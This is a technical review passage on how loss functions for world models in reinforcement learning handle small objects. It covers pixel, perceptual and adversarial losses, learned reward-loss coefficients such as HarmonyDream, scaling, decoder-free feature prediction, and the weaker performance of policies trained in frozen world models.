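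In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2015) trained a network to predict the sixth frame of a video from the first five. The videos showed computer-generated heads turning at a constant speed. When trained with squared error alone, the network got the angle and basic shape right but largely left out the eyes and ears. When an adversarial loss was added with a coefficient of 0.0002, it rendered both in sharp detail.

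*Representation Learning* explains this in terms of salience. Ears are not much brighter or darker than the skin around them, so they add little squared error, but their shape and position are so consistent that a discriminator easily learns to detect them. Although he co-wrote that chapter, Goodfellow (2017) gives a different explanation in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. He says the network could not predict exactly where the head would be, and the average of many slightly different heads has hardly any ears.

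Lotter and colleagues' measurements can't rule out either explanation. They used a linear regression to estimate the starting angle from the network's internal state, and it explained 99.4 percent of the angle's variance. Since the angles were spread evenly over 180 degrees, this leaves a typical error of about 4 degrees. On a head 100 pixels wide, that error moves a point on the surface by up to 3.5 pixels, enough to smear an ear. But the internal state may encode the angle more precisely than a linear regression can show.

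The adversarial loss had almost no effect on how well the regression could recover the facts that define each video. The score for the main component of face shape went from 0.877 to 0.873, and for the fourth component from 0.705 to 0.686. The ears returned to the picture without any clear change in the internal state's information about the head.

That makes sense for ears, because every head has them in the same place, so a decoder can draw them from the angle and shape of the head alone. But the position of a ping-pong ball on a table doesn't follow from the rest of the scene, so the latent state has to record it. The ears are therefore good evidence that an adversarial loss can improve a decoder, but weak evidence that it can preserve a small object whose position varies.

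### Invented detail and the pixel term

A discriminator that sees one frame at a time can only check whether the frame looks real, so a sharp ball drawn in the wrong place can score as well as one drawn in the right place. For an agent, a misplaced ball may be worse than a missing one, because it leads the agent to act confidently on a false position.

Lotter and colleagues also gave their discriminator the earlier frames, which should have exposed such errors. But when the network erred, it often produced a realistic face that did not quite match the person in those frames, and a larger adversarial coefficient made this worse. They note that people also struggle to recognize an unfamiliar face from a new angle.

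The usual reply is that the adversarial loss makes the image sharp, while the squared error keeps its content close to the real image. Lotter and colleagues found the squared error useful even when the adversarial loss had a high weight, because it stabilized and sped up training. They also initialized the generator from a network trained on squared error alone.

The anchor is weakest for small objects, though. Leaving out a four-pixel ball with a contrast of 1 adds 4 to the summed squared error, and drawing it in the wrong place adds 8. The difference is about 0.001 when averaged over 4,096 pixels. If the adversarial term is −log D(x̂) with a coefficient of 0.1, a one percent increase in D(x̂) is enough to give the misplaced ball a lower total loss than no ball. For a 400-pixel object, D(x̂) would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7. A higher weight on the real ball's pixels doesn't change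 this comparison, because it raises the loss for omitting the ball and for misplacing it by the same amount. But it increases the advantage of drawing the ball in the right place over both, so it still trains the encoder more strongly to record where the ball is.

Comparing features with those of the real frame can also anchor the generator. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a driving simulator whose video generator learns to match the overall distribution of a slower teacher model's output. This objective shares the adversarial loss's weakness of rewarding what is typical, though it differs in form from the one above. With this objective alone, the generator produced malformed small objects and glowing highlights in long videos. Adding LPIPS between generated and real frames reduced the glow around taillights and preserved road markings and the outlines of small objects. The evidence is a set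 of example frames, with no count of objects kept or lost.

### Loss recipes in current world models

Many recent world models, including Simulus, train in two stages. The first stage trains a tokenizer, which is an encoder and decoder for images, and the second trains a dynamics model to predict the compressed images. The dynamics model never receives the original pixels, so the tokenizer's loss determines which objects the dynamics model can learn about.

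For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues train the tokenizer with squared error and LPIPS but no adversarial term. They also hide a random share (up to 90 percent) of each image's patches from the encoder, and they found that this made generated videos more spatially consistent. The tokenizer stays frozen while the dynamics model learns.

The tokenizers in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) are first trained with absolute pixel error and a distance between VGG features. A second stage adds a loss based on optical flow and another based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together. A Gram matrix sums over all positions, so it captures texture but not where the texture is. Fine-tuning adds an adversarial loss. *Horizon Imagination* (2026) uses a Cosmos image tokenizer in a reinforcement learning agent but replaces the absolute error with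 squared error, which worked better in its experiments.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model with much stronger compression. Each block of 32 by 32 pixels over eight frames contains 24,576 color values, which the encoder reduces to 64 numbers. Those 64 numbers have to encode a distant traffic light along with everything else in its block. Besides the losses on the image, Russell and colleagues use a loss with a coefficient of 0.1 to train the compressed representation itself to resemble the features of DINO, a pretrained vision network.

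The table gives the coefficients of the losses on the image.

| Model | Pixel error | Perceptual loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | squared: 1 | LPIPS: 0.2 | none |
| Horizon Imagination | squared: 1 | VGG-19 features: 1, with further weights for each layer | none |
| GAIA-2 | absolute: 0.2; squared: 2 | LPIPS: 0.1 | 0.1, for the decoder only |

These coefficients are not comparable between models, because the losses have different scales. Suppose a reconstruction has a mean squared error of 0.001 and an LPIPS distance of 0.1. With GAIA-2's coefficients, the squared error contributes 0.002 to the total and LPIPS contributes 0.01, although its coefficient is 20 times smaller. Dreamer 4 removes the difference in scale by dividing each loss by a running estimate of its size. Its perceptual term contributes about a fifth as much as the squared error.

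GAIA-2's adversarial loss can't recover an object that is missing from the latent state. Russell and colleagues add this loss only after they have trained the encoder, and they keep the encoder frozen while the loss trains the decoder. If the 64 numbers leave out the traffic light, the decoder can't reliably reconstruct it. Freezing the encoder also prevents the adversarial loss from pushing useful information out of the latent state. The loss improves how the video looks without changing the dynamics model's inputs or targets. In all three models, the pixel and perceptual losses do train the encoder, so they can affect which objects it encodes.

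### Tests of more than image quality

The Cosmos tokenizers' main results are scores for reconstructed images and videos, but different scores can rank the same models differently. On a standard set of photographs, at 16-fold compression in each direction, the newer version of the continuous image tokenizer had a signal-to-noise ratio 7.65 decibels higher than the older one, which corresponds to a squared error nearly six times lower. The newer version did slightly worse on a measure of how closely the reconstructions resemble real photographs as a group, scoring 4.294 against 3.823, where lower is better. Neither score shows whether a small object is preserved in the reconstruction.

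*PixWorld* (2026) includes a more useful test, on a model that generates new views of a 3D scene. The model is trained with pixel and perceptual losses, plus a third loss that compares features from a network pretrained on 3D geometry. Without this third loss, a score for the accuracy of camera positions fell from 0.642 to 0.562 and the images matched the real views less closely, but scores for visual quality barely changed. The result supports feature losses, provided that the network that supplies the features was trained on something relevant. It also shows that generated images can look just as good when the layout of the scene is wrong, which would matter to a robot.

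In robotics, *RepWAM* (2026) compares tokenizers while keeping the rest of the model fixed. It concludes that a latent space trained only for appearance lacks the structure a robot needs to follow instructions and relate its movements to the scene. This is a reason not to rely on pixel error, and it applies equally to a perceptual loss that only makes pictures look better.

*WAM-RL* (2026) offers some evidence for plain pixel error. It uses the difference between predicted and observed images as a reward for a robot's policy, so it doesn't test a decoder's loss. A measure based on optical flow separated successful attempts from failures most clearly, but squared pixel error led to the highest task success, at 21 percent. The paper suggests that pixel error penalizes unfamiliar actions more strongly, which keeps the policy stable.

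The most radical proposal is to drop the pixel term. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes AI agents' attempt to replace Dreamer's pixel loss with features from a vision-language model. The attempt did not test the idea, because the agents' version of Dreamer was broken, received dummy rewards and blocked the new loss from training the decoder. Before the experiment, a researcher who co-wrote one of the two papers behind the idea had told Trehan and Chopra that this was among the first things they had tried, and that in their experience perceptual losses "can fail to capture fine-grained ...". This is one researcher's recollection, without published numbers, but it fits the example of the shifted line. If a loss hardly changes when a line moves by one pixel, training does little to make the encoder record exactly where the line is. The developers of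 the DIAMOND world model likewise argue that small visual details can matter to an agent.

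## Balancing reward prediction against picture reconstruction

Another way to train a world model is to keep the plain image loss and give the reward loss more weight. This avoids having to identify the pixels that matter, because the reward loss already trains the encoder to record whatever predicts the reward. The reward loss has little influence mainly because the image has 12,288 values and the reward has one, a ratio set by the camera's resolution rather than by importance. If a larger coefficient on the reward loss makes up for this imbalance, the encoder should record the ball, and the plain image loss is then enough to teach the decoder to draw it.

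In the earlier example, the latent state can store only one number. Omitting the background adds 30 to the image loss and omitting the ball adds 4. Suppose now that the reward is proportional to the ball's brightness and has a variance of 1. With a coefficient of b on the reward loss, omitting the ball adds 4 + b to the total, so the latent state stores the ball if

4 + b > 30

that is, if b is above 26. A coefficient of 10 is too small and 100 is more than enough, while every pixel keeps a weight of 1.

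### What a larger reward coefficient changes

Ma and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 10 and 100 in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark: pulling up a lever, pulling a handle and hammering. Larger coefficients made the agents learn much faster. The best value was 100 for the lever and 10 for the handle.

Ma and colleagues compared coefficients on the lever task by training models on the same 250,000 recorded steps. They then gave each model 15 frames of a recording in which the robot fails to lift the lever and had it predict the next 35. The model with the default coefficient of 1 had learned a false correlation between the movements of the arm and the lever, and it predicted the wrong rewards. An agent that practices inside such a model can earn reward for a lift that would fail in reality. The model with a coefficient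 of 100 made correct predictions.

This is a single recording, but a broader test gave a consistent result. On all three tasks, a small network recovered the true positions of the relevant objects more accurately from the latent states of models with a larger reward coefficient.

Removing the image loss gave poor results that varied widely between runs. The original Dreamer's developers had already tried learning from rewards alone, and Ma and colleagues add that raising the reward coefficient doesn't make this approach work. With the coefficient at 100, removing the image loss even raised the mean squared error of the predicted rewards, from 0.379 to 0.416. Images probably help because they provide a detailed training signal at every step, including steps where the reward carries little information. Agents such as MuZero and TD-MPC2 learn without a decoder, but Dreamer works better with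 both losses.

### Learning the coefficients

The best coefficient differed tenfold between two tasks for the same robot arm, so Ma and colleagues looked for a way to set it automatically. The simplest rule would divide each loss by its current value, which brings every loss to 1. But training measures losses on small batches of data, so these coefficients would jump around. Their method, HarmonyDream, instead learns one number σ for each loss L and minimizes

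L/σ + log σ

The first term favors a large σ and the second a small one. With E[L] as the average loss, the minimum is where

−E[L]/σ² + 1/σ = 0, which gives σ = E[L]

The coefficient 1/σ therefore scales the average loss to 1. A reward loss of 0.01 gets a coefficient of 100, and the coefficient keeps growing as the model's reward predictions improve. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, it grew so large that the dynamics loss diverged. Ma and colleagues therefore replaced log σ with log(1 + σ), which changes the condition to

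−E[L]/σ² + 1/(1 + σ) = 0

and the solution to

σ = (E[L] + √(E[L]² + 4·E[L])) / 2

For a reward loss of 0.01, σ is now about 0.105 and the coefficient about 9.5.

| Average loss | Coefficient with log σ | Coefficient with log(1 + σ) | Loss after weighting, with log(1 + σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

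The correction slows the coefficient's growth without setting an upper limit. For small losses, the coefficient is roughly 1/√E[L]. With the correction, the weighted losses are no longer equal. If the reward loss is 0.01 and the image loss is 1, the image loss is still about 6.5 times larger after weighting. If the losses are 1 and 100, which have the same ratio, the weighted image loss is only 1.6 times larger.

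An older method, uncertainty weighting, has a similar formula but a different purpose. It estimates how noisy each predicted value is and gives noisier values less weight. For an output with N values that share one noise level, Ma and colleagues write it as

L/σ + N · log σ

With uncertainty weighting, the minimum is at σ = E[L]/N, where N is the number of predicted values, so the weighted loss is N. This is 12,288 for the image and 1 for the reward, so the imbalance that HarmonyDream is meant to remove remains. Uncertainty weighting follows from maximum likelihood if every pixel counts as a separate measurement. HarmonyDream lacks that justification because it treats the whole image as one item, but it worked better than uncertainty weighting in a comparison on three tasks, each from a different benchmark.

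### Results on robots and video games

On simulated robot tasks, HarmonyDream raised DreamerV2's success rates or returns by 10 to 69 percentage points, with five runs per task. In two hard Meta-world tasks, DreamerV2 learned nothing useful, while HarmonyDream succeeded more than 75 percent of the time at pushing an object and more than 90 percent at assembling parts. On RLBench, another set of robot-arm tasks, it gained 28 points at pushing a button and 50 at reaching a target. It also helped when the colors, floor, lighting and camera position changed at random in every episode.

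HarmonyDream also beat hand-tuned reward coefficients on most tasks, though perhaps not only because it found a better reward coefficient. The hand-tuned versions left the image and dynamics coefficients unchanged, whereas HarmonyDream also changes the balance between those two losses, which affects how much detail is worth recording. Fixing the dynamics coefficient at 1 made HarmonyDream only slightly worse, but the image coefficient could still change, so the test doesn't rule out an effect from that balance.

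HarmonyDream helped little where images are clean and the important objects are easy to see. It barely improved on DreamerV3 in Crafter, a simple survival game, and on the standard DeepMind Control tasks its only noticeable gain over DreamerV2 was with the four-legged robot. Ma and colleagues expected this, since the image loss already covers the task-relevant parts of such images.

HarmonyDream also tests its method on Atari 100K, which gives an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Random play scores 0 and a human scores 100 percent. The method raised DreamerV3's mean from 108 to 136.5 percent, the best result at the time (2024) for an agent that doesn't search ahead through possible moves. About half of the gain comes from Gopher, where the score rose from 4,936 to 13,043, adding 14.5 points to the mean. The median also rose, from 42 to 67.1 percent, so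 the improvement isn't limited to Gopher.

Later results disagree about the size of the benefit. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, list a mean of 115.0 percent for DreamerV3 and 120.0 percent for HarmonyDream. Gopher alone adds 9.8 points to HarmonyDream's mean, so the other 25 games together got worse. *EDELINE* (2025) supports the method more strongly. Its world model generates frames with a diffusion model, and learning the coefficients for the image and reward losses raised the mean from 167.4 to 186.6 percent, averaged over three runs. Its formula uses the original log σ, so the correction doesn't seem to be necessary in every model.

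The benchmark's mean score has become less trusted since 2024. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, point out that agents get extremely high scores in a few easy games, such as Breakout, Boxing and Krull, which inflate the mean. They report the interquartile mean instead, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, has no world model and averages the value estimates of five networks. In the table, EASimulus is Peng and colleagues' extension of Simulus that also learns to predict where the picture will change.

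| Agent | Year | Mean (%) | Interquartile mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmonyDream, Ma and colleagues' runs | 2024 | 136.5 | – |
| HarmonyDream, in Peng and colleagues' comparison | 2026 | 120.0 | 56 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 156.6 | – |
| EDELINE | 2025 | 186.6 | 94 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 181.8 | 100 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | – | 96 |

### Equal scales are a convention

Learned coefficients can also hurt performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried them in DyMoDreamer, the agent with an extra input for moving regions. Its standard version uses fixed coefficients of 1 for predicting the image, the reward and whether the episode continues, and 0.5 and 0.1 for the two parts of the dynamics loss. The learned coefficients did about as well as the fixed ones in Pong but worse in Krull, Boxing and Road Runner. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because DyMoDreamer has more losses to balance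 and the learning rate was too high for the changing coefficients.

Another possible reason is that some losses should stay small. HarmonyDream's formula pulls even DyMoDreamer's minor loss for frame differences toward the size of the image loss. EDELINE applies the formula only to the image and reward losses, not to the end-of-episode loss.

The size of a loss is a poor guide to its importance. A reward loss can be small because the reward is only one number, because it rarely changes, or because the model already predicts it well. Raising the coefficient makes sense when the loss is small because the reward is a single number, but not when the model already predicts it well, and the formula sets the coefficient the same way in both cases.

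It also depends on arbitrary units. At the start of training in the ball example, when the latent state stores neither the ball nor the background, the image loss is 34 and the reward loss is 1. Scaling the two losses to be exactly equal makes the reward coefficient 34 times the image coefficient, which is above the threshold of 26 needed for the latent state to store the ball. With the corrected formula the ratio is about 22, so it stores the background instead. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the task unchanged but raises the reward loss to 100, and then the latent state stores the ball.

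Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the method from experiments and intuition, and they leave better measures of each loss's contribution to future work. One result supports the method. The learned reward coefficient was higher for the lever than for the handle, as was the best hand-tuned value.

Current world models handle the difference in scale between the reward and image losses in several ways. DreamerV3 keeps fixed coefficients but compresses large values with a logarithmic function and predicts the reward as a choice among ranges of values. This makes the reward loss larger, but Ma and colleagues still found it a hundred times smaller than the image loss on RLBench. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), which describes a model for learning many tasks at once, adopts HarmonyDream's corrected formula. Peng and colleagues use learned coefficients in their version of DreamerV3.

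*Simulus* (2025) describes a simpler solution, which is to average the prediction loss over an image's codes instead of summing it, so that images with more codes don't automatically count for more. In Dreamer, averaging over an image's 12,288 values would shift the balance as much as multiplying both the reward and dynamics coefficients by 12,288. The largest reward coefficient in the Meta-world trial was 100, so averaging could easily give reward prediction too much weight.

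Dreamer 4 divides each loss by a running estimate of its size, which resembles HarmonyDream without the correction. But if Dreamer 4's frozen tokenizer has left out a ball, changing the reward coefficient cannot recover it. The same is true of Simulus.

### When there is little reward to amplify

A larger coefficient can only amplify information the reward contains. If a robot gets a reward of 1 about once in a thousand steps, the reward's variance is about 0.001. In the ball example, the reward coefficient would then have to be more than 26,000 times the image coefficient, even if the ball's brightness predicted the reward perfectly. HarmonyDream's corrected formula gives a ratio of about 1,100 at the start of training.

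The original formula gives 34,000, which is enough, but it sets the reward coefficient to 1,000. Each rare success that the model fails to predict therefore adds about 1,000 to a total in which the average image loss is 1. The correction keeps training stable but leaves sparse rewards too weak. Before the first success, the reward is always zero, so no coefficient helps.

The experiments mostly avoid this situation. Ma and colleagues left out most RLBench tasks, which have only sparse rewards and also require demonstrations and specialized networks. For the button task, they used a dense reward based on the distance between the gripper and the button and on how far the robot had pressed the button. To write such a reward, a person must already have identified the gripper and the button as relevant, as they would when drawing a mask. HarmonyDream's success on this task is therefore weak evidence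 that reward can replace human knowledge of the relevant objects.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach to scarce reward. It trains agents that read and write text to predict their next observation while they learn from reward. This prediction loss is also dense enough to dominate learning from a sparse reward, so the method multiplies it by

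λ = max(0, 1 − average return / maximum return)

The coefficient on the observation loss is 1 when the agent always fails, 0.75 at a quarter of the maximum return, and zero at the maximum. Unlike in Dreamer, this loss competes with the policy's own update rather than with reward prediction. But the rule fits the early stage of a sparse-reward task better than a larger reward coefficient does, because until the agent succeeds, observations are almost all it has to learn from. For a camera-based agent, the original problem then returns, because a model trained with a plain image loss at that stage can still leave out the ball.

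## The case for uniform weights or no decoder

Some researchers see no need to decide which pixels matter. One group weights all pixels equally and expects larger models and more data to capture small objects. Another removes the decoder, so there are no pixel errors to weight.

### Keeping every detail

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), who present the DIAMOND world model in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, weight all pixels equally. Like people who draw masks, they observe that an agent's decision can depend on something tiny, such as a traffic light or a distant pedestrian. But they conclude that the model should keep all the visual detail, because the information a task requires is hard to define in a setting like driving. They attribute lost details to compression into a small set of discrete codes, not to the equal weighting of pixels.

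DIAMOND therefore has no compact latent state. Its network D receives past frames, past actions and a noisy version of the next frame, and learns to output the clean one:

L = average of ‖D(noisy next frame, past frames, past actions) − next frame‖²

The loss gives every pixel the same weight. To generate a frame, the model starts from noise and runs the network three times. A single pass gives the average of the possible outcomes. In the game Boxing, this blurs the opponent, because the model can't predict how the opponent will move. With further passes, the model settles on one outcome and the picture becomes sharp.

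Alonso and colleagues trained DIAMOND and IRIS, which compresses frames into discrete codes, on the same 100,000 frames of expert play per game. In IRIS's version of Asterix, an enemy turned into a reward and back within four frames. DIAMOND's frames had no such errors. The full DIAMOND agent also scored 3,699 in Asterix, against 854 for IRIS, and 20,673 in Road Runner, against 9,615. In Bank Heist, however, it scored 20, against 53 for IRIS and 649 for DreamerV3.

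These comparisons support generating frames without a compact code, but they don't test equal weights, because both models weight all pixels equally. For both sets of recordings, extra weight on the ball raised the mean Pong return of policies trained in DIAMOND's world model, so the equally weighted loss could probably be improved even without a compact code.

Alonso and colleagues also trained a larger version of their model, with 381 million parameters instead of 4 million, on 87 hours of the shooting game *Counter-Strike*. The larger model wrongly let players jump again in mid-air, because the recordings contain few such attempts. The researchers expect larger models and more data to fix many of these errors, but not the model's short memory.

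### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the general case for relying on scale. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually overtook those systems. A ball mask looks like another example of built-in knowledge, and Lu and colleagues cite the essay when they list their own hand-chosen masks as a limitation.

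Sutton's argument is much weaker against learned weights, such as those from a policy or from the effects of actions, because these can also improve with computation. Equal weights are also a human choice. They rank the contents of an image by area and squared contrast, and the argument gives no reason to think a general learning method would arrive at that ranking.

### What scaling has fixed so far

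Fixed pixel weights matter only when capacity or training is limited, so the case for scale depends on whether larger models and more data remove those limits. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* by training video models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of first-person recordings of people handling objects. Each model received one frame, a text description and the person's movements, and predicted the next 16 frames. The team measured how well the predicted outlines of the hands and handled objects overlapped with the real ones.

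Both scores rose with more data, but the score for objects stayed far below the score for hands. In one example, the model placed the hands almost perfectly, but the sheet of paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. Drawing the person's skeleton into the model's input improved the hands so much that training on 1,000 hours of video with the skeleton gave better hands than training on 30,000 hours without it. Even then, the object score leveled off well below the hand score. The test included only objects large enough to outline accurately, so it may understate the problem for small objects such as a ball.

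Dong and colleagues found one change that raised the level at which the object score settled. They adjusted the amount of noise during training so that the model learned less from the scene's overall appearance and more from the movement of the handled objects. This is good evidence that what the training signal emphasizes still matters at 30,000 hours. But a large gap remained, so changing the emphasis was not enough either.

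Larger models help with small objects. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes five versions of a game model with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. A linear readout recovered the ball's position more accurately with each increase in size. None of the versions put extra weight on the ball, so it is unclear how much smaller a model with that weighting could be while matching their accuracy.

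Replacing guidance with scale can also take a lot of compute. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained video models to show a small Rubik's Cube after each of nine given moves. The camera shows only three faces, so the model has to keep track of hidden stickers. After 1.5 million training videos, a model with a billion parameters had a lower prediction error than one with 70 million, but it got all the visible stickers right in only 3.67 percent of the frames they checked, compared with 41 percent for the smaller model. The compression step had preserved every sticker they checked, so it did not cause the mistakes.

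With enough training, the larger model reached 83.7 percent, but this took about 30 times the computation that the 70-million-parameter model had used to reach 44.6 percent. Guo and colleagues also trained a model with only 20 million parameters to predict the stickers' colors explicitly and use those predictions when generating video. This raised its accuracy from 31.1 to 67.3 percent with the same number of training videos. Like a mask, this method directs the model toward the information that matters, though it does not weight pixels.

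Results in robotics are similarly mixed. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), image quality kept improving as the model grew from 50 to 100 million parameters, while success on robot tasks stayed at 91.0 percent. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports that more training data improved predictions but had no significant effect on robot planning, although longer training did improve planning. Both used fairly limited tests, and harder tasks might have revealed a benefit. Still, a lower image loss doesn't by itself show that a model has captured what the task needs. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits a formula that forecasts the loss of a driving model with 9 billion parameters, but that forecast can't be used to determine whether the model will preserve distant traffic lights.

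### Why pixel variance can mislead

Critics of decoders argue that the content that dominates pixel error tends to be the wrong content. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this by filtering photographs. They ranked the patterns in a set of images by how much of the pixel variance each one explains, then trained classifiers on images that contained only the top or only the bottom patterns. On the TinyImageNet dataset, the top patterns, which explained 90 percent of the variance, gave a test accuracy of 45 percent. The bottom patterns explained only 20 percent but gave 55 percent. (The two sets overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100.)

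An autoencoder also learns the top patterns first, as the earlier example of a ball and a background shows when the latent state has room for both. In a linear autoencoder that starts with very small parameters, each pattern's signal at first grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the pattern's total variance. The total variance is 30 for the background and 4 for the ball. When the background's signal has grown a thousandfold, the ball's has grown only about 2.5-fold. Giving the ball's pixels 7.5 times the weight would make the two signals grow equally fast.

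A moving ball is harder to capture because, if it can appear in any of 1,000 separate places, its variance is spread over about 1,000 patterns, each with a variance of about 0.004. This calculation overstates the difficulty, since a nonlinear encoder can describe the position with two numbers, but it helps explain why such an object may take so long to learn.

Balestriero and LeCun's other results are more favorable to decoders. For images without a background, reconstruction and recognition needed largely the same patterns, even when the latent state was a fifth the size of the image. They also trained two autoencoders to the same reconstruction error, one with an added classification loss, and accuracy on a ten-class task ranged from about 50 percent to almost 90 percent. A decoder is therefore compatible with useful features if another loss guides the encoder and there is enough capacity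 for both.

Hiding parts of the input, as Dreamer 4 does when training its tokenizer, can also help, but adding Gaussian noise provably makes no difference in the linear case. Recognizing what a photograph shows is also a different task from controlling a robot, which may require knowing the position of a large, plain wall more than its fine texture.

### Predicting values or features

MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, trains its world model only on quantities that its planner uses. It predicts the reward, the value and the best moves for several steps ahead, and its main loss is

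L = Σₖ [ L(rewardₖ) + L(valueₖ) + L(policyₖ) ]

where k counts the steps. Nothing in this loss compares a prediction with an image. Researchers call a model value equivalent if, for a chosen set of policies and value functions V, it gives the same result as the real environment in

expected value of r + γ · V(s′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ a factor that discounts later rewards. As in value-aware model learning, the model can ignore whatever never affects the reward.

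Both approaches depend on good estimates of value. *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* (Tomar, Mishra et al., 2021) tested losses of this kind on simulated robots in front of distracting videos. The losses did worse than predicting the reward and the next latent state, perhaps because the value estimates were too noisy. TD-MPC2, a later agent for continuous control, combines reward and value prediction with a loss that trains its predicted latent state to match the encoder's output for the real next image.

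That additional loss is a form of feature prediction, which can also work without any reward. Feature prediction can collapse if the encoder gives every image the same output, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Meta's V-JEPA models train the encoder in a way that avoids this, and later stages can keep it frozen. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and trains a second network to predict how the encoder's features change after a robot's actions. The loss is the absolute difference between predicted and real features. To plan, the system searches for the actions whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image.

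But both the loss and the distance to the goal still weight every image patch equally. The encoder divides an image of 240 by 320 pixels into 300 patches, so an object that fills one patch gets 1/300 of the weight in each. As in a perceptual loss, contrast probably matters less, but area still matters.

The order in which abilities appeared fits this account. In simulation, moving the gripper to a target took about 10²⁰ floating-point operations of training, and doing so while holding an object took about three times as many. In another task, the robot had to push an object and then return the arm to where it started, so the start and goal images differed only in the object's position. No model succeeded at this task with fewer than about 10²² training operations. On a real arm, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67 percent of grasping trials but 27 percent of pick-and-place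 trials.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, change the loss in a way that should help small objects more. They keep most of DreamerV3 but replace the image loss with

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between feature i, predicted from the latent state, and feature j of the encoder's output. The first term rewards correct predictions, and the second prevents collapse by keeping the features from duplicating one another. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature that varies slightly counts as much as one that varies a lot. The encoder still has to produce a feature for the ball, but the ball's small area no longer reduces that feature's share of the loss.

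On 20 standard robot-control tasks, R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. It did much better than both on five tasks with tiny objects, including a ball a twelfth of its usual size. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for DreamerV3 implemented in the same code. Morihira and colleagues leave moving backgrounds to future work. These could be a problem because a swaying tree can supply uncorrelated features as easily as a ball can.

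Decoder-free agents used to do worse than Dreamer in the survival game Crafter. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) closed that gap by predicting continuous features.

### What a decoder still offers

Supporters of decoders reply that images still provide a training signal when the agent earns no reward. Experiments by Tomar and colleagues partly support this argument. Their simple agent predicted rewards and latent states, and it beat Dreamer in tasks with frequent rewards and video backgrounds. However, its latent states collapsed when it was trained without reward prediction. Tomar and colleagues warn that the same can happen if an agent receives no reward for a long time.

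Tomar and colleagues therefore tried reconstruction on a task with sparse rewards, catching a ball in a cup. Reconstructing only the relevant parts on a black background was enough for robust performance. Segmentation Dreamer later used the same kind of target. The result comes from a single task, and they left open how an agent could find the relevant parts by itself. It is good evidence for using masks rather than a plain image loss, and for using some kind of reconstruction rather than reward alone. It is less informative about newer forms of feature prediction, which also learn from every image and have their own protection against collapse.

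Decoders also let people inspect predictions. Lu and colleagues found the missing balls and impossible bounces in Pong by watching generated games. Zholus and colleagues train a separate decoder for this purpose, and it has no effect on the world model. But their decoder also generates the three frames between each pair of predicted frames, so a convincing video may contain details that the world model never predicted.

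### Strong agents with weak world models

Much of the evidence for any of these methods comes from the return of an agent that learned together with its world model. Lu and colleagues show why this evidence can mislead. They trained five agents to play Pong, froze each agent's final world model, and trained a new policy inside it using the agent's original learning method and no further experience from the real game.

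The first two columns of numbers show the real-game returns of the original agents and the new policies. The last two come from a separate test that extended the agent's training by 50%, with the world model either still learning or frozen.

| World model | Original agent | New policy in frozen model | Continued training, model updated | Continued training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
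| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

All five new policies did much worse than the original agents. In a larger test on 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse in 23 games with DreamerV3, 22 each with TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 with STORM. Lu and colleagues left out DIAMOND because it would have taken too much compute. Each result comes from one training run, but the pattern is too consistent to be mostly luck.

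One explanation is that ordinary training keeps correcting the model. Suppose the policy learns a trick that works only because the model draws the ball in the wrong place. The trick fails in the real game, the failure enters the training data, and the model's next updates reduce the error. The model therefore only needs to be accurate for a few steps around the current policy's behavior. But a new policy trained in a frozen model can exploit the same error indefinitely.

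The continued-training results support this explanation for DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER, but not for Simulus, which did better with a frozen model. STORM hardly changed in this comparison, though its return fell to −7.2 when Lu and colleagues froze its model much earlier. Missing detail is also unlikely to explain every drop. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 of the 26 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play scores about 10,800. Those policies were probably stuck repeating useless actions.

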